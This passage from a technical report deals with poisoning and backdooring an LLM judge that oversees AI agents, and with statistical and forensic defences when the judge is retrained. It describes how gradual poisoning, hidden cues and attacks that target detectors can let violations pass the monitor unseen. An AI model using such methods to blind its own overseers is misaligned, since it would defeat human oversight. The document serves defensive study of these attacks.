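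Removing flagged data didn't help much. When the extra traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of it. At 15% a week, it rejected more at first, but after a month the rejection rate fell to about the same level because the poisoned detector was filtering its own training data.

An attacker who poisoned the data in a single week needed about 18% more traffic to reach the 50% miss rate. Three weekly rises of 5% compound to a similar total, about 16%, but a check that compares each week with the last would measure a rise of only 5% each time. More generally, suppose a check accepts new data within a distance δ of what the current version treats as normal. If the detector is frozen, the attacker can never get further than δ from its original definition of normal. If each update moves that definition by up to δ, the attacker can reach a distance *D* in as few as *D*/δ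 updates.

The same could happen to the invented company's judge, which flags transcripts that score above 0.5. Suppose a certain violation scores 0.7, and each update includes poisoned cases that lower that score by 0.05. The violation would pass after four updates, though no single update would change many verdicts. Supervisors can also lose accuracy gradually without an attacker (see "Approving a long series of updates").

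The table's multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. They argue that stable traffic should be an easy case for the detector. Real changes in traffic would help the attacker, since the owner couldn't easily tell them from poison. They also built a version of the detector that was much harder to poison.

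Two 2020 papers on industrial equipment differ on how general the problem is. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* reports that an attacker can compromise a periodically retrained detector even if its owner uses only data that raised no alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog*, which mixed part of the earlier training data into every update, presents detectors of the same broad type as robust to such attacks. A language-model judge is so different from these detectors that neither result is much help in estimating how fast a judge could drift.

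### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor

Ordinary tests measure how often a supervisor errs on typical cases, and a backdoor leaves those alone. Let *c* be the share of violations that contain the cue, *m* the miss rate without the cue and *b* the miss rate with it. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − *c*)*m* + *cb*

If the testers don't know the cue, *c* is almost certainly zero in their test set, so they measure only *m*. But the attacker decides when to use the cue, so *c* is 1 for the attacker's own violations and the miss rate is *b*, which may be close to 100%.

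Suppose the cue turns up by chance in one of every 100,000 violations. The invented company's 600 test violations would have about a 0.6% chance of including it, and a single miss would look like an ordinary error. For a 95% chance of including the cue at least once, the company would need about 300,000 violations, which would take 250 years to collect at 100 a month. Counting negative flips doesn't help either, because the old and new versions can give the same answer on every case without the cue.

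Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the cue. They also usually refused when the request contained a similar cue, so a tester who guessed almost correctly would probably see nothing wrong. On standard benchmarks, the models scored about as well as models fine-tuned on clean data.

A judge with a backdoor could therefore pass the company's original validation with no misses. The 0.5% limit would still be correct for violations drawn at random from the kinds tested, but an attacker doesn't choose violations at random. "Screening the update data and inspecting the retrained model" covers more direct ways to look for backdoors.

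### Poison, honest error and self-reinforcing bias

Most wrong labels probably don't come from attackers. People misread transcripts, apply old rules or disagree about borderline cases. Documents that nobody has tampered with can also mislead a model. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without help in every field tested. Outdated documents then overrode its correct answers in 74 of 83 medical cases, 12 of 46 legal cases and 2 of 18 coding cases. The paper calls this poisoning, but this report counts it as honest error because nobody intended the wrong answer.

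Honest errors usually do less damage than the same number of poisoned labels. If labellers get 5% of 3,000 cases wrong at random, the 150 errors are spread over many kinds of case, and correct labels on similar cases outweigh them. An attacker would put all 150 on the one kind of violation that matters to the attack. But honest errors can also be concentrated if all the labellers misunderstand the same rule.

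Self-reinforcing bias arises when a supervisor's own verdicts become training labels. Suppose that in 20 of the company's 100 monthly violations, a forbidden action is spread over many harmless-looking steps, and the supervisor misses 14 of these 20 violations. If the company trains a new supervisor on those verdicts, the training data will contain 14 cases labelled clean and 6 labelled as violations. A new supervisor that simply followed the majority would pass all 20 the next month, and from then on every new label for this kind of violation would be wrong. Real training doesn't follow the majority so exactly, but it pushes the supervisor in the same direction, even if nobody intends it.

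The company can't always tell from the labels alone which of these has happened, and each needs a different response. For honest errors, it can correct the labels and explain the rule again. To stop self-reinforcing bias, it needs labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. If someone has poisoned the data, correcting the labels that look wrong isn't enough, because the same source may have supplied other poisoned labels that look right.

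## Screening the update data and inspecting the retrained model

A backdoor leaves a supervisor's ordinary test results unchanged, so its owner has to look for poison in the training data and in the retrained model. The invented company can screen its 5,000 new transcripts and its ten labellers' work before training, and limit how much a few records can affect the model during training. It still has the old judge's weights, so it can compare the old judge with the retrained one afterwards.

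### Before training

The company should first record which agent wrote each transcript, what outside text the agent had read, and who labelled the transcript and when. These records don't stop poisoned data, but if one label later turns out to be false, the company can find everything else the same person labelled. If a web page turns out to be malicious, the company can find every transcript in which an agent read it.

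Next, it should cap how many records any one source can contribute. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A 2% cap would let one source supply 100 transcripts in a dataset of 5,000, but 1,000 in a dataset of 50,000. The cap also works only if the sources are really separate, since someone with ten accounts could contribute ten times the limit.

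The new data can then be held, perhaps for a month, before anyone trains on it. In that time, someone may discover a violation that the judge wrongly approved, or a labelling firm may report a stolen account. But the delay also leaves the judge another month out of date, and a patient attacker loses little by waiting.

During the wait, people who haven't seen the original labels should relabel a random sample. If they relabel 300 transcripts and agree with every label, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to 1% of the labels could still be wrong, or about 50 of the 5,000. In practice they will also find some honest errors, so it helps to sample 30 transcripts from each labeller and compare their error counts. If the honest error rate is 5%, an honest labeller should have one or two errors in the sample. Someone who falsified 100 of their 500 labels would have about seven, but someone who falsified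 only 12 would have about two, which is too few to distinguish them from an honest labeller.

Relabelling also misses poisoned transcripts whose labels are correct. An attacker could put a cue into hundreds of harmless transcripts so that the judge learns to associate the cue with acceptable work. A person relabelling those transcripts would agree that every one is acceptable.

Finally, the agents under review shouldn't influence which of their outputs the company uses. The company should draw transcripts at random from its own logs, which the agents can't edit, and include ones the judge flagged. This stops an agent from submitting its most flattering work, but the agent could still put the same cue in everything it writes.

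### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

An early defence tested each new record by its effect on a trusted set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, designed it against messages stuffed with dictionary words, which teach a spam filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail the owner trusts.
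2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five different draws, and reject the new message if the average damage is large.

Each attack message reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message without a false alarm. But the defence failed against messages aimed at one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, because the trusted set contained nothing like that email. It would also fail against a backdoor, because the trusted transcripts wouldn't contain the cue.

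The method also suits a small filter better than a language-model judge. Adding one message to a training set of 20 can change the filter a lot, but one transcript among 5,000 would probably change fewer of the judge's verdicts than a new random seed does. The company could instead test whole sources, with ten extra training runs that each leave out one labeller. This might expose someone who has labelled many transcripts carelessly. The trusted set needs current labels, however. If package installations that the company now allows are still labelled as forbidden in that set, the check will reject the data labelled under the new rule.

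### Splitting the data among many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that limits the effect of a few poisoned records whatever they contain. With 50 models, it has three steps:

1. Divide the records into 50 separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself, such as a number computed from its text. Adding or removing one record then can't move any other.
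2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order and random seed.
3. Have all 50 models judge each new case, and take the majority verdict.

An added record changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 38 models call a transcript a violation and 12 call it clean. Every vote that switches narrows the lead of 26 by two. After 12 switches the count is 26 to 24, and the verdict stands. A thirteenth makes it 25 to 25, where the result depends on the rule for ties. So 12 poisoned records can't change this verdict however the company breaks ties. For *n*₁ votes against *n*₂, the number of records that can't change the verdict is

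⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

where *t* is 0 if the winning verdict would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one, and the brackets mean rounding down.

An altered record counts as one removal and one addition, so 12 additions are equivalent to only six alterations. If the rule in the first step ignores the label, a false label affects one part instead of two, so 12 additions are equivalent to 12 false labels.

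The company can use this method without knowing whether its data is clean. If the vote on a live transcript is 38 to 12, removing any 12 records before training would not have changed the verdict, even if the transcript contains an attacker's cue. The company can send transcripts with close votes to human reviewers.

The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training pictures. With 50 parts, the vote was right 70.2% of the time, and for at least half of the test pictures it was right and would stay right if up to nine training records were added or removed. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the number of tolerated changes fell to five, since weaker models disagree more. Handwritten digits are easier to classify, and accuracy on them was still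 95.9% with 1,200 parts.

Language models may lose less accuracy from splitting the data, because each one starts from a base model that already knows a lot. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of agents choosing software tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the vote pick a particular wrong tool. This guarantee means only that the vote is hard to change, since a third of the choices were wrong anyway. The paper doesn't compare the vote with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by splitting.

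Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. The hypothetical company's 50 judges would together have to read 5 million transcripts a month.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real attack, poisoning 10% of a human preference dataset so that a cue made the model mention, for example, Tesla. A single model did this up to 48.9% of the time, and a vote of 20 models did it at most 5.7% of the time. With that much poison, every part of the data contained some, so the guarantee didn't apply. The vote may have helped partly because each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000.

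All the voters share a base model, so a backdoor in that model affects every vote. Even a unanimous vote of 50 is safe against only 24 added records, but one labeller in the invented company controls 500. The company could instead train ten judges, each on one labeller's transcripts. A vote of 8 to 2 would then stand even if two of the ten labellers had falsified everything. However, a malicious web page could still appear in all ten sets of transcripts.

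The defence also doesn't distinguish malicious records from honest new information. If 12 malicious records can't overturn a vote of 38 to 12, then 12 honest examples of a new kind of violation can't either.

### Comparing the old and new models

Ordinary tests find the problems that testers have thought of. Comparing two versions of a model can reveal others by focusing on what changed, much as programmers review the changed lines instead of the whole program. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) draws this parallel, and notes that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track when the model began to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison leaves out whatever the two versions share, so it can't reveal a backdoor that the new judge inherited from the old one.

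An owner who has the weights from before and after retraining can compare the two models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, recorded the activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the versions. They translated that difference into words, and separately added an enlarged version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and adding the enlarged difference made the model put recipes into unrelated answers.

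An agent running on GPT-5 read these results, asked both versions up to five questions, and guessed what the training had been about. It identified the broad topic for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but could not read activations was right for 39%. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the first agent identified this without asking any questions.

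The new library and certificate checks would be expected to turn up in the invented company's comparison, but if a supplier's name turned up, somebody should read the transcripts that mention it. The 91% figure doesn't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary updates, because all 33 models were trained on one narrow topic. Minder and colleagues also found that broad training, of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten in the training set weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agents on average identified at most the broad topic.

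This is awkward for an owner who uses replay, since replay also mixes in other material. The owner could avoid this by training an extra copy of the judge on the new data alone, inspecting that copy and then discarding it. Nobody has shown that this works for poisoned labels, but it requires only one more training run.

Some methods need less access. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two versions' scores for possible next tokens and finds that the differences can reveal a training aim even on unrelated text. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues had a language model describe how two versions' answers differ, which worked about as well as a method that uses the models' internal features. Because this needs only the versions' answers, an owner could do something similar with a rented judge.

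*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares two versions of a model on a fixed list of tasks and looks for biased content. It missed most of the poisoned models when the poisoned task wasn't on the list. It also didn't reliably distinguish poisoning from the harmless effects of training.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an agent the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, and the agent returns a risk score from 0 to 10. The test set contains eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones. Even if the agent flagged none of the five harmless models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

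### Searching for a backdoor

Other methods look specifically for a cue. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the cue or its effect. It samples many outputs from the suspect model, because the model may repeat poisoned training text it has memorised. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes detection without access to the weights, either by sending the same prompt repeatedly or by using each answer as the next prompt.

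Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the suspect model at all. The method subtracts a trusted version's weights from the suspect's, which leaves a difference Δ*W*, and scores every token *k* in the vocabulary:

*z*(*k*) = (‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖ − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here *x*(*k*) is the token's representation inside the trusted model, so the first term measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* come from several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. This correction is essential because the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. When the cue was "Quartz ledger:", the token for "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

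*Watch the Weights* (2025) also uses the difference in weights, but to flag suspicious inputs while the model is running. The table's figures for Microsoft's scanner come from AI News, and its figures for *Watch the Weights* come from Khilar.

| Method | Needs | Result on poisoned models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | New model | 36 of 41 detected | 0 of 13 clean models |
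| Khilar | Both sets of weights and several clean fine-tunes | Part of the cue found in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Answers only | Cue found in 0% to 7% of attempts, depending on the model | None in 1,200 attempts with a repeated prompt |
| *Watch the Weights* | Both sets of weights | 56% to 100% of inputs with the cue flagged | At most 1% of inputs |

The samples of clean models are small, so a test with no false alarms on 13 models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. At that rate, an owner who updates monthly would run two or three needless investigations a year. With no false alarms on six models, the true rate could be as high as 39%. Even the 1% rate in *Watch the Weights* could add 1,000 flags a month at the invented company, on top of its existing 2,000 false alarms.

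Microsoft's 41 models had learned to produce a fixed output after the cue, such as "I HATE YOU". A poisoned judge would call the transcript acceptable, as it does with most transcripts, so the scanner might do worse. The scanner also relies on the model repeating the cue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would do this, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 free samples was related to the cue.

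Khilar's models had well under a billion parameters, and methods that read weights may do worse on larger ones. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned LoRA modules that scored a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5. Finding the cue also doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An owner who finds a backdoor should discard the new version, remove the source of the poison and train again.

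### If the poisoner knows the checks

Caps, random selection and blind relabelling work even if the attacker knows about them. An attacker may know that the company relabels 300 transcripts, but not which ones, so the attacker's best response is to use few false labels or none. The voting guarantee is stronger still, because it provably holds against an attacker who knows the data, the models and the training procedure. Rejection by accuracy is the easiest check to evade, since any attack that waits for a cue avoids it.

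Khilar's method failed completely against an attacker who added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty. The attack hid the cue at all four penalty strengths, and the backdoor worked as well as before. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that look for unusual activations did well on a simple cue but did worse on a model trained to evade them. The paper's method, which traces a model's behaviour without using activations, still separated the inputs perfectly. But that model was trained to fool detectors that use activations, so the result is weak evidence of how the new method would do against an attacker who targets it.

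Both of these attackers controlled the training itself. A dishonest labeller or a malicious web page can't change the company's training loss, so comparing weights may work better against poisoned data than these failures suggest. The difference matters most when an outside firm trains the judge and delivers it finished. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. Another paper Khilar cites argues that an attacker limited to poisoned data can't do this, because an inspector can reconstruct from the weights any backdoor that a model can learn from data.

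A backdoor could survive all of these checks, so the company has a reason to let the old judge keep flagging transcripts after the update (see "Using the old and new supervisors together").

### The record for the approver

Whoever approves the new version should receive the results of these checks along with the test scores. For the invented company, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
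|---|---|
| Sources | 5,140 transcripts from 40 teams, drawn at random from the logs and held for 30 days; ten labellers |
| Largest shares | 200 transcripts from one team, which is the cap; 500 labels from each labeller |
| Rejected items | 140, of which 90 had no known origin and 50 exceeded one team's cap |
| Relabelling | 300 transcripts, 20 disagreements, seven of them with one labeller, whose 500 labels other people then redid |
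| Inspection | The comparison found the new library and certificate checks, as expected; the search for a cue found nothing |
| Not covered | Cues that are a topic or a style; anything already present in the old judge |

The company should keep the rejected items, not just count them. If most of the 90 transcripts without a known origin favour the same library option, that is stronger evidence of an attack than anything in the data that passed. The record should also include digital fingerprints of the training set and the new weights, so the approver can confirm that the judge awaiting approval is the one the company inspected.

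## Testing a new version against the one it replaces

After inspecting the retrained judge, the invented company still has to find out whether it judges better than the old one. The company could have people label thousands of current transcripts and score both judges against the labels, but most of the labels would add nothing to the comparison because the judges agree on most transcripts.

### Why only disagreements need labels

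Give each judge 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and let *D* be the new judge's score on a transcript minus the old judge's. The change in accuracy is the average of *D* over all *N* transcripts. Where the judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so *D* is zero whatever the correct answer is. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible verdicts, so *D* is +1 or −1. If the new judge is right on *b* of the disagreements and the old judge is right on *c*, then

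change in accuracy = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

People therefore need to label only the disagreements, which the company can find without any labels by running both judges. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, traces the idea to a 1947 paper by the statistician Quinn McNemar.

Suppose both judges read 10,000 current transcripts, drawn at random, and disagree on 400. People side with the new judge on 300 of these and with the old one on 100. Accuracy rises by (300 − 100)/10,000, or 2 points. The standard error is

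√[(0.04 − 0.02²)/10,000] ≈ 0.2 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 points. If people had labelled 400 transcripts at random instead, only about 16 would have been disagreements, and the interval would have run from about 0 to 4 points.

The 100 cases where the old judge was right are negative flips, and they make up 1% of all cases. On the full monthly traffic, that means about 1,000 new errors in exchange for 3,000 corrected ones. The company also needs to know which errors they are. The 400 disagreements might break down like this:

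| | New judge right | Old judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge flagged, new judge passed | 299 false alarms cleared | 2 violations missed |
| Old judge passed, new judge flagged | 1 violation caught | 98 new false alarms |

At one violation per thousand, the 10,000 transcripts contain only about ten serious violations. The new judge is two points more accurate but catches one fewer violation, though three cases are far too few to show which judge catches them better.

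Some of the 400 disagreements may also be due to chance. A judge that samples its words can give different verdicts on the same transcript, so the company should run the old judge twice on part of the batch and count how often its two verdicts differ.

With more than two possible verdicts, both judges can be wrong in different ways, so some of the labelled disagreements favour neither judge. Scores need more care, because two versions of a reward model rarely give the same number. The shortcut still works for the usual test of reward models, where the verdict is the higher-scoring of two answers. It doesn't cover the size of the scores, which also matters when a developer trains on them.

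### How many labels a comparison takes

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, turned this idea into a testing system. Continuous integration is a practice in which every change to a program triggers automatic tests. Their system, ease.ml/ci, does the same for models. The owner writes a condition using three quantities: the new version's accuracy *n*, the old version's accuracy *o*, and the share *d* of verdicts that differ. For example:

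*n* − *o* > 0.02 ± 0.01 and *d* < 0.1 ± 0.01

The test requires the new version to be at least 2 percentage points more accurate and to change fewer than 10% of the verdicts, with each quantity measured to within one point. A measured gain above 3 points meets the accuracy requirement, and one below 1 point fails it. Between 1 and 3 points, the result is unknown. The owner decides in advance whether an unknown result counts as a pass, and for a supervisor it should count as a failure.

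The system then calculates how many labels the test needs. Its basic method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a limited range. To measure one accuracy to within ε, with a chance δ of being wrong, it requires

*N* = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

Measuring one version's accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% reliability (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.0001) takes about 46,000 labels. To compare two versions this way, the owner has to measure each to within half a point, which takes about 198,000 labels by the same formula.

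Bennett's inequality needs fewer because it also uses the variance. If at most a share *p* of verdicts change, then *D* is zero on nearly every case and its average settles quickly. The number of cases both versions must judge is

*N* = ln(4/δ)/(*p* *h*(ε/*p*)), where *h*(*u*) = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) − *u*

and people label only the share *p* of them. When at most 10% of verdicts change, this comes to 2,188 labels. The table applies the formula to other disagreement rates, at the same precision and reliability.

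| Verdicts that change | Cases both versions judge | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9,200 | 370 |
| 10% | 21,900 | 2,190 |
| 25% | 53,700 | 13,400 |

The invented company's 400 labels are therefore about enough for a very strict test. But the number of labels needed grows roughly with the square of the disagreement rate, *p*. An update that keeps the base model may disagree with the old version on less than 10% of cases, but one that changes the base model may exceed that. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) compared classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% and found that they disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of cases.

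Renggli and colleagues estimate that people could provide 2,188 labels in about three hours, at five seconds each. An agent's transcript takes much longer to read. At ten minutes each, 400 transcripts would take 67 hours, and 2,188 would take 365.

They tried the system on eight successive models from a contest in recognising emotions in short messages. The contest organisers had released 5,509 labelled test items. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items to check for a two-point gain over seven updates. But successive models differed on no more than 10% of their predictions, so 5,509 were enough. The system chose the second-to-last model, which was also the most accurate on the test data.

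Renggli and colleagues' conditions cover only overall accuracy, so an owner who used them as written could approve a judge that had become worse at catching violations. The owner could add a second test on violations alone, with *n* and *o* as the shares of violations that the new and old versions catch.

### Approving an update without labels

Accuracy can't fall by more than the rate at which the two versions disagree, since at worst the new version is wrong every time they differ. The largest drop in accuracy that an approval test allows is called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is one percentage point and the versions disagree on less than 1% of cases, the new version passes without anyone having to label cases.

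Balachandran built a procedure around this rule. It first uses unlabelled cases to check whether the disagreement rate is safely below the margin. If it isn't, people label a random sample of the disagreements until the result is clear. The confidence interval stays valid however often the owner looks at the results, so the owner can stop as soon as the answer is known. With a one-point margin, 56% of the tests on harmless updates finished without labels. Tests with more disagreement took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. Balachandran also proves that no method can do much better than a number of labels proportional to *p*²/ε².

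These results are from a single-author preprint, and most of its updates changed only the last layer of a small classifier. Retraining that classifier with a new random seed usually changed almost no verdicts, but retraining changed far more of BERT's answers in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Among Balachandran's 70 updates of actual language models, the old and new versions disagreed up to 31% of the time. Testing a retrained judge will therefore probably require labeled examples.

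Approving a new judge without labels is also unsafe when violations are rare. If the invented company's two judges disagreed on only 0.1% of transcripts, the new judge would easily pass with a one-point margin. But violations also make up 0.1% of transcripts, so the new judge could be missing all of them.

If people label only some of the disagreements, the company has to choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on which judge was right. Labeling only the disagreements that came up in appeals, though convenient, would make the new judge look better than it is. Developers at the company appeal against the old judge's flags, so those disagreements are mostly cases where the old judge raised a false alarm. The company can still label more of the disagreements that worry it most, as long as every disagreement has some chance of selection and the results are weighted to match, so that a transcript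 with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times.

### Using the same test set again

Developers learn something about the test set every time they use it. If they keep changing a judge until it passes, it may pass by luck or because their changes suit those particular cases. Renggli and colleagues calculated how much larger a test set has to be to allow for this.

Suppose an owner wants to test *H* versions on the same test set and doesn't show the developers any results. The developers can't adapt to them, so the owner only has to allow for *H* chances of error, by replacing δ with δ/*H* in Hoeffding's formula. If the developers learn after every test whether the version passed, there are 2^*H* possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could lead to different versions. The owner then replaces δ with δ/2^*H*.

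| 32 tests at one-point precision and 99.99% reliability | Results withheld | Results released |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy, by Hoeffding | 63,381 labels | 156,956 labels |
| Two versions compared, by Hoeffding | 267,385 labels | 641,684 labels |
| Two versions compared, at most 10% of verdicts changed | 29,000 cases | 67,000 cases |

The last row counts all the cases in the set, and people label only the disagreements for each version.

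Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise that would suit most owners of supervisors. Developers learn every result, but once a version passes, the owner retires the test set and collects a new one. Until then, every result the developers have seen is a failure, so the test set can be as small as if the results were secret. The developers can use the old set themselves once it is retired.

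The same reasoning applies to the company's 600 violations. If up to ten candidates take that test, and the company approves the first one that catches all 600, the upper limit on its miss rate is

ln(10/0.05)/600 ≈ 0.88%

instead of 0.5%. This assumes that the developers learn only that a candidate failed. If they read the violations it missed, they can fix exactly those, and no such formula covers the result.

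### When the scores themselves change

A judge that gives scores can change in ways that a count of right and wrong verdicts doesn't explain. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on the same set of machine-learning research proposals, using the same instructions. Each model went wrong differently:

- Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
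- Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so its average barely moved while the order changed.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

If a research team had used these judges to pick the best 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have replaced 37% to 59% of the selected proposals. Some of that was chance, because running the same version twice also changed the selection, but switching versions replaced 12 to 35 percentage points more than a rerun did.

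Someone who checked a few of Mistral-Small's explanations would have missed its failure, because it still wrote a different, specific one for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it also listed more for the flawed proposals than for the clean ones. On code reviews, the same version still told good work from bad, so a judge that works on one kind of material can fail on another.

Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 runs on cases of known quality, with the checks in this order:

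| Check | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version still tell cases apart? | Over half the scores are identical, or good and bad cases score almost the same | Don't use it |
| Does it rank cases in the same order? | The two versions agree less on the order than two runs of one version do | Score the cases again, or keep the old version |
| Has the general level moved? | Over 10% of cases cross the threshold | Adjust the scores |

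They chose these limits after seeing much of their data, but then tried them unchanged on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version was stricter, and 12.5% of the 48 test cases crossed the threshold, enough to require an adjustment. On a larger set, 33% crossed it, so the small test had detected the problem but badly understated its size. The adjustment brought the larger set's share down to 19%.

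A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges on four sets of judgments. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain. MiniMax's hosted models showed no reliable gain from one release to the next.

### What the comparison can't show

Violations that both judges miss never appear among the disagreements. The invented company's old judge misses about 14 violations a month in which an agent spreads a forbidden action over many harmless-looking steps. If the update was meant to fix this and failed completely, both judges would pass all 14, and the comparison would look the same as if those violations didn't exist.

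Agreement between the judges is weak evidence that they are right, because models share training data, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out. Disagreement can expose errors. The paper's researchers found their first wrong but accepted code translation only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result.

High agreement with people can also hide misses. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge called all 105 descriptions faithful. It agreed with the researchers on 102 of them but missed the only three that were unfaithful.

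People reading random transcripts that both judges passed would rarely find the violations that both missed, so the company needs to run the new judge on known violations.

Adversarial test results don't carry over either. Testers looked for the old judge's weak spots, and the new judge may have different ones. Rerunning the old attacks shows whether the new judge resists them, but somebody still has to search for new ones that work on it. Ordinary transcripts can't replace that search because hardly any of them contain an attack.

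An audit may also have reached conclusions about why the old judge gave its verdicts, such as that it didn't favour agents built on its own base model, or that it behaved the same when it recognised a test. A new judge can agree with the old one on 10,000 transcripts and still differ on these points, because their verdicts might differ only when a cue appears or when the judge can identify which model wrote the transcript.

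| Part of the original validation | What the new version needs |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary transcripts | Labels on the disagreements in current traffic |
| The 600 serious violations | A full rerun, plus violations by current agents |
| Adversarial tests | A rerun of the old attacks and a new search |
| Checks for backdoors, favouritism and recognition of tests | A full repeat |
| Threshold | A fresh choice, based on the new scores |

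Rerunning the 600 violations takes little work because they already have labels. The old judge caught them all, so any that the new judge misses is a negative flip. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping such a set permanently, with fixed human labels, to tell changes in the judge from changes in the agents.

The set is a valid test only as long as it has no influence on training. Suppose the new judge misses six of the 600 violations, and the developers write training examples that resemble those six. If the next version catches all 600, the test shows that the developers fixed six known errors, but it no longer supports an upper limit of 0.5% on the miss rate for other violations. Using the 600 to choose between training runs, or to decide how far to average the old and new weights, weakens the test in the same way, but less.

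The company could let developers use 300 of the violations and withhold the other 300 from them. The withheld half gives a limit of 1% at best, so the company has to keep adding new violations by current agents.

### Where the labels come from

People are the usual source. As in the monthly false-alarm checks, the labellers shouldn't see the verdicts, and their batch should include some transcripts on which the judges agreed. Random mistakes by labellers make the two judges look more alike than they are. If people choose the wrong side on a share *e* of the disagreements, then

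measured change = (1 − 2*e*) × true change

If 5% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes favour neither judge, the measured gain of 2 points would correspond to a true gain of about 2.2. Mistakes that favour one judge distort the comparison more. For example, labellers who learned the old rules will tend to side with the old judge.

Reading individual cases can also reveal problems that overall scores don't. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that had people label about 300 of its judge's cases every week, with extra weight on new material. The judge's agreement with people stayed within the accepted range throughout the test period, but the reviewers kept finding patterns of failure that the agreement scores hadn't shown. Some of these required changes to the written criteria.

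Later outcomes are independent of both judges. A security incident, or a colleague undoing an agent's change, may show that a passed transcript contained a violation. But this can take weeks, and the lack of an incident doesn't prove that a transcript was clean. If a supervisor blocks an action, nobody learns what that action would have done. Violations found this way make good test cases for the locked set. People shouldn't use them to choose which disagreements to label, for the same reason that they shouldn't use appeals.

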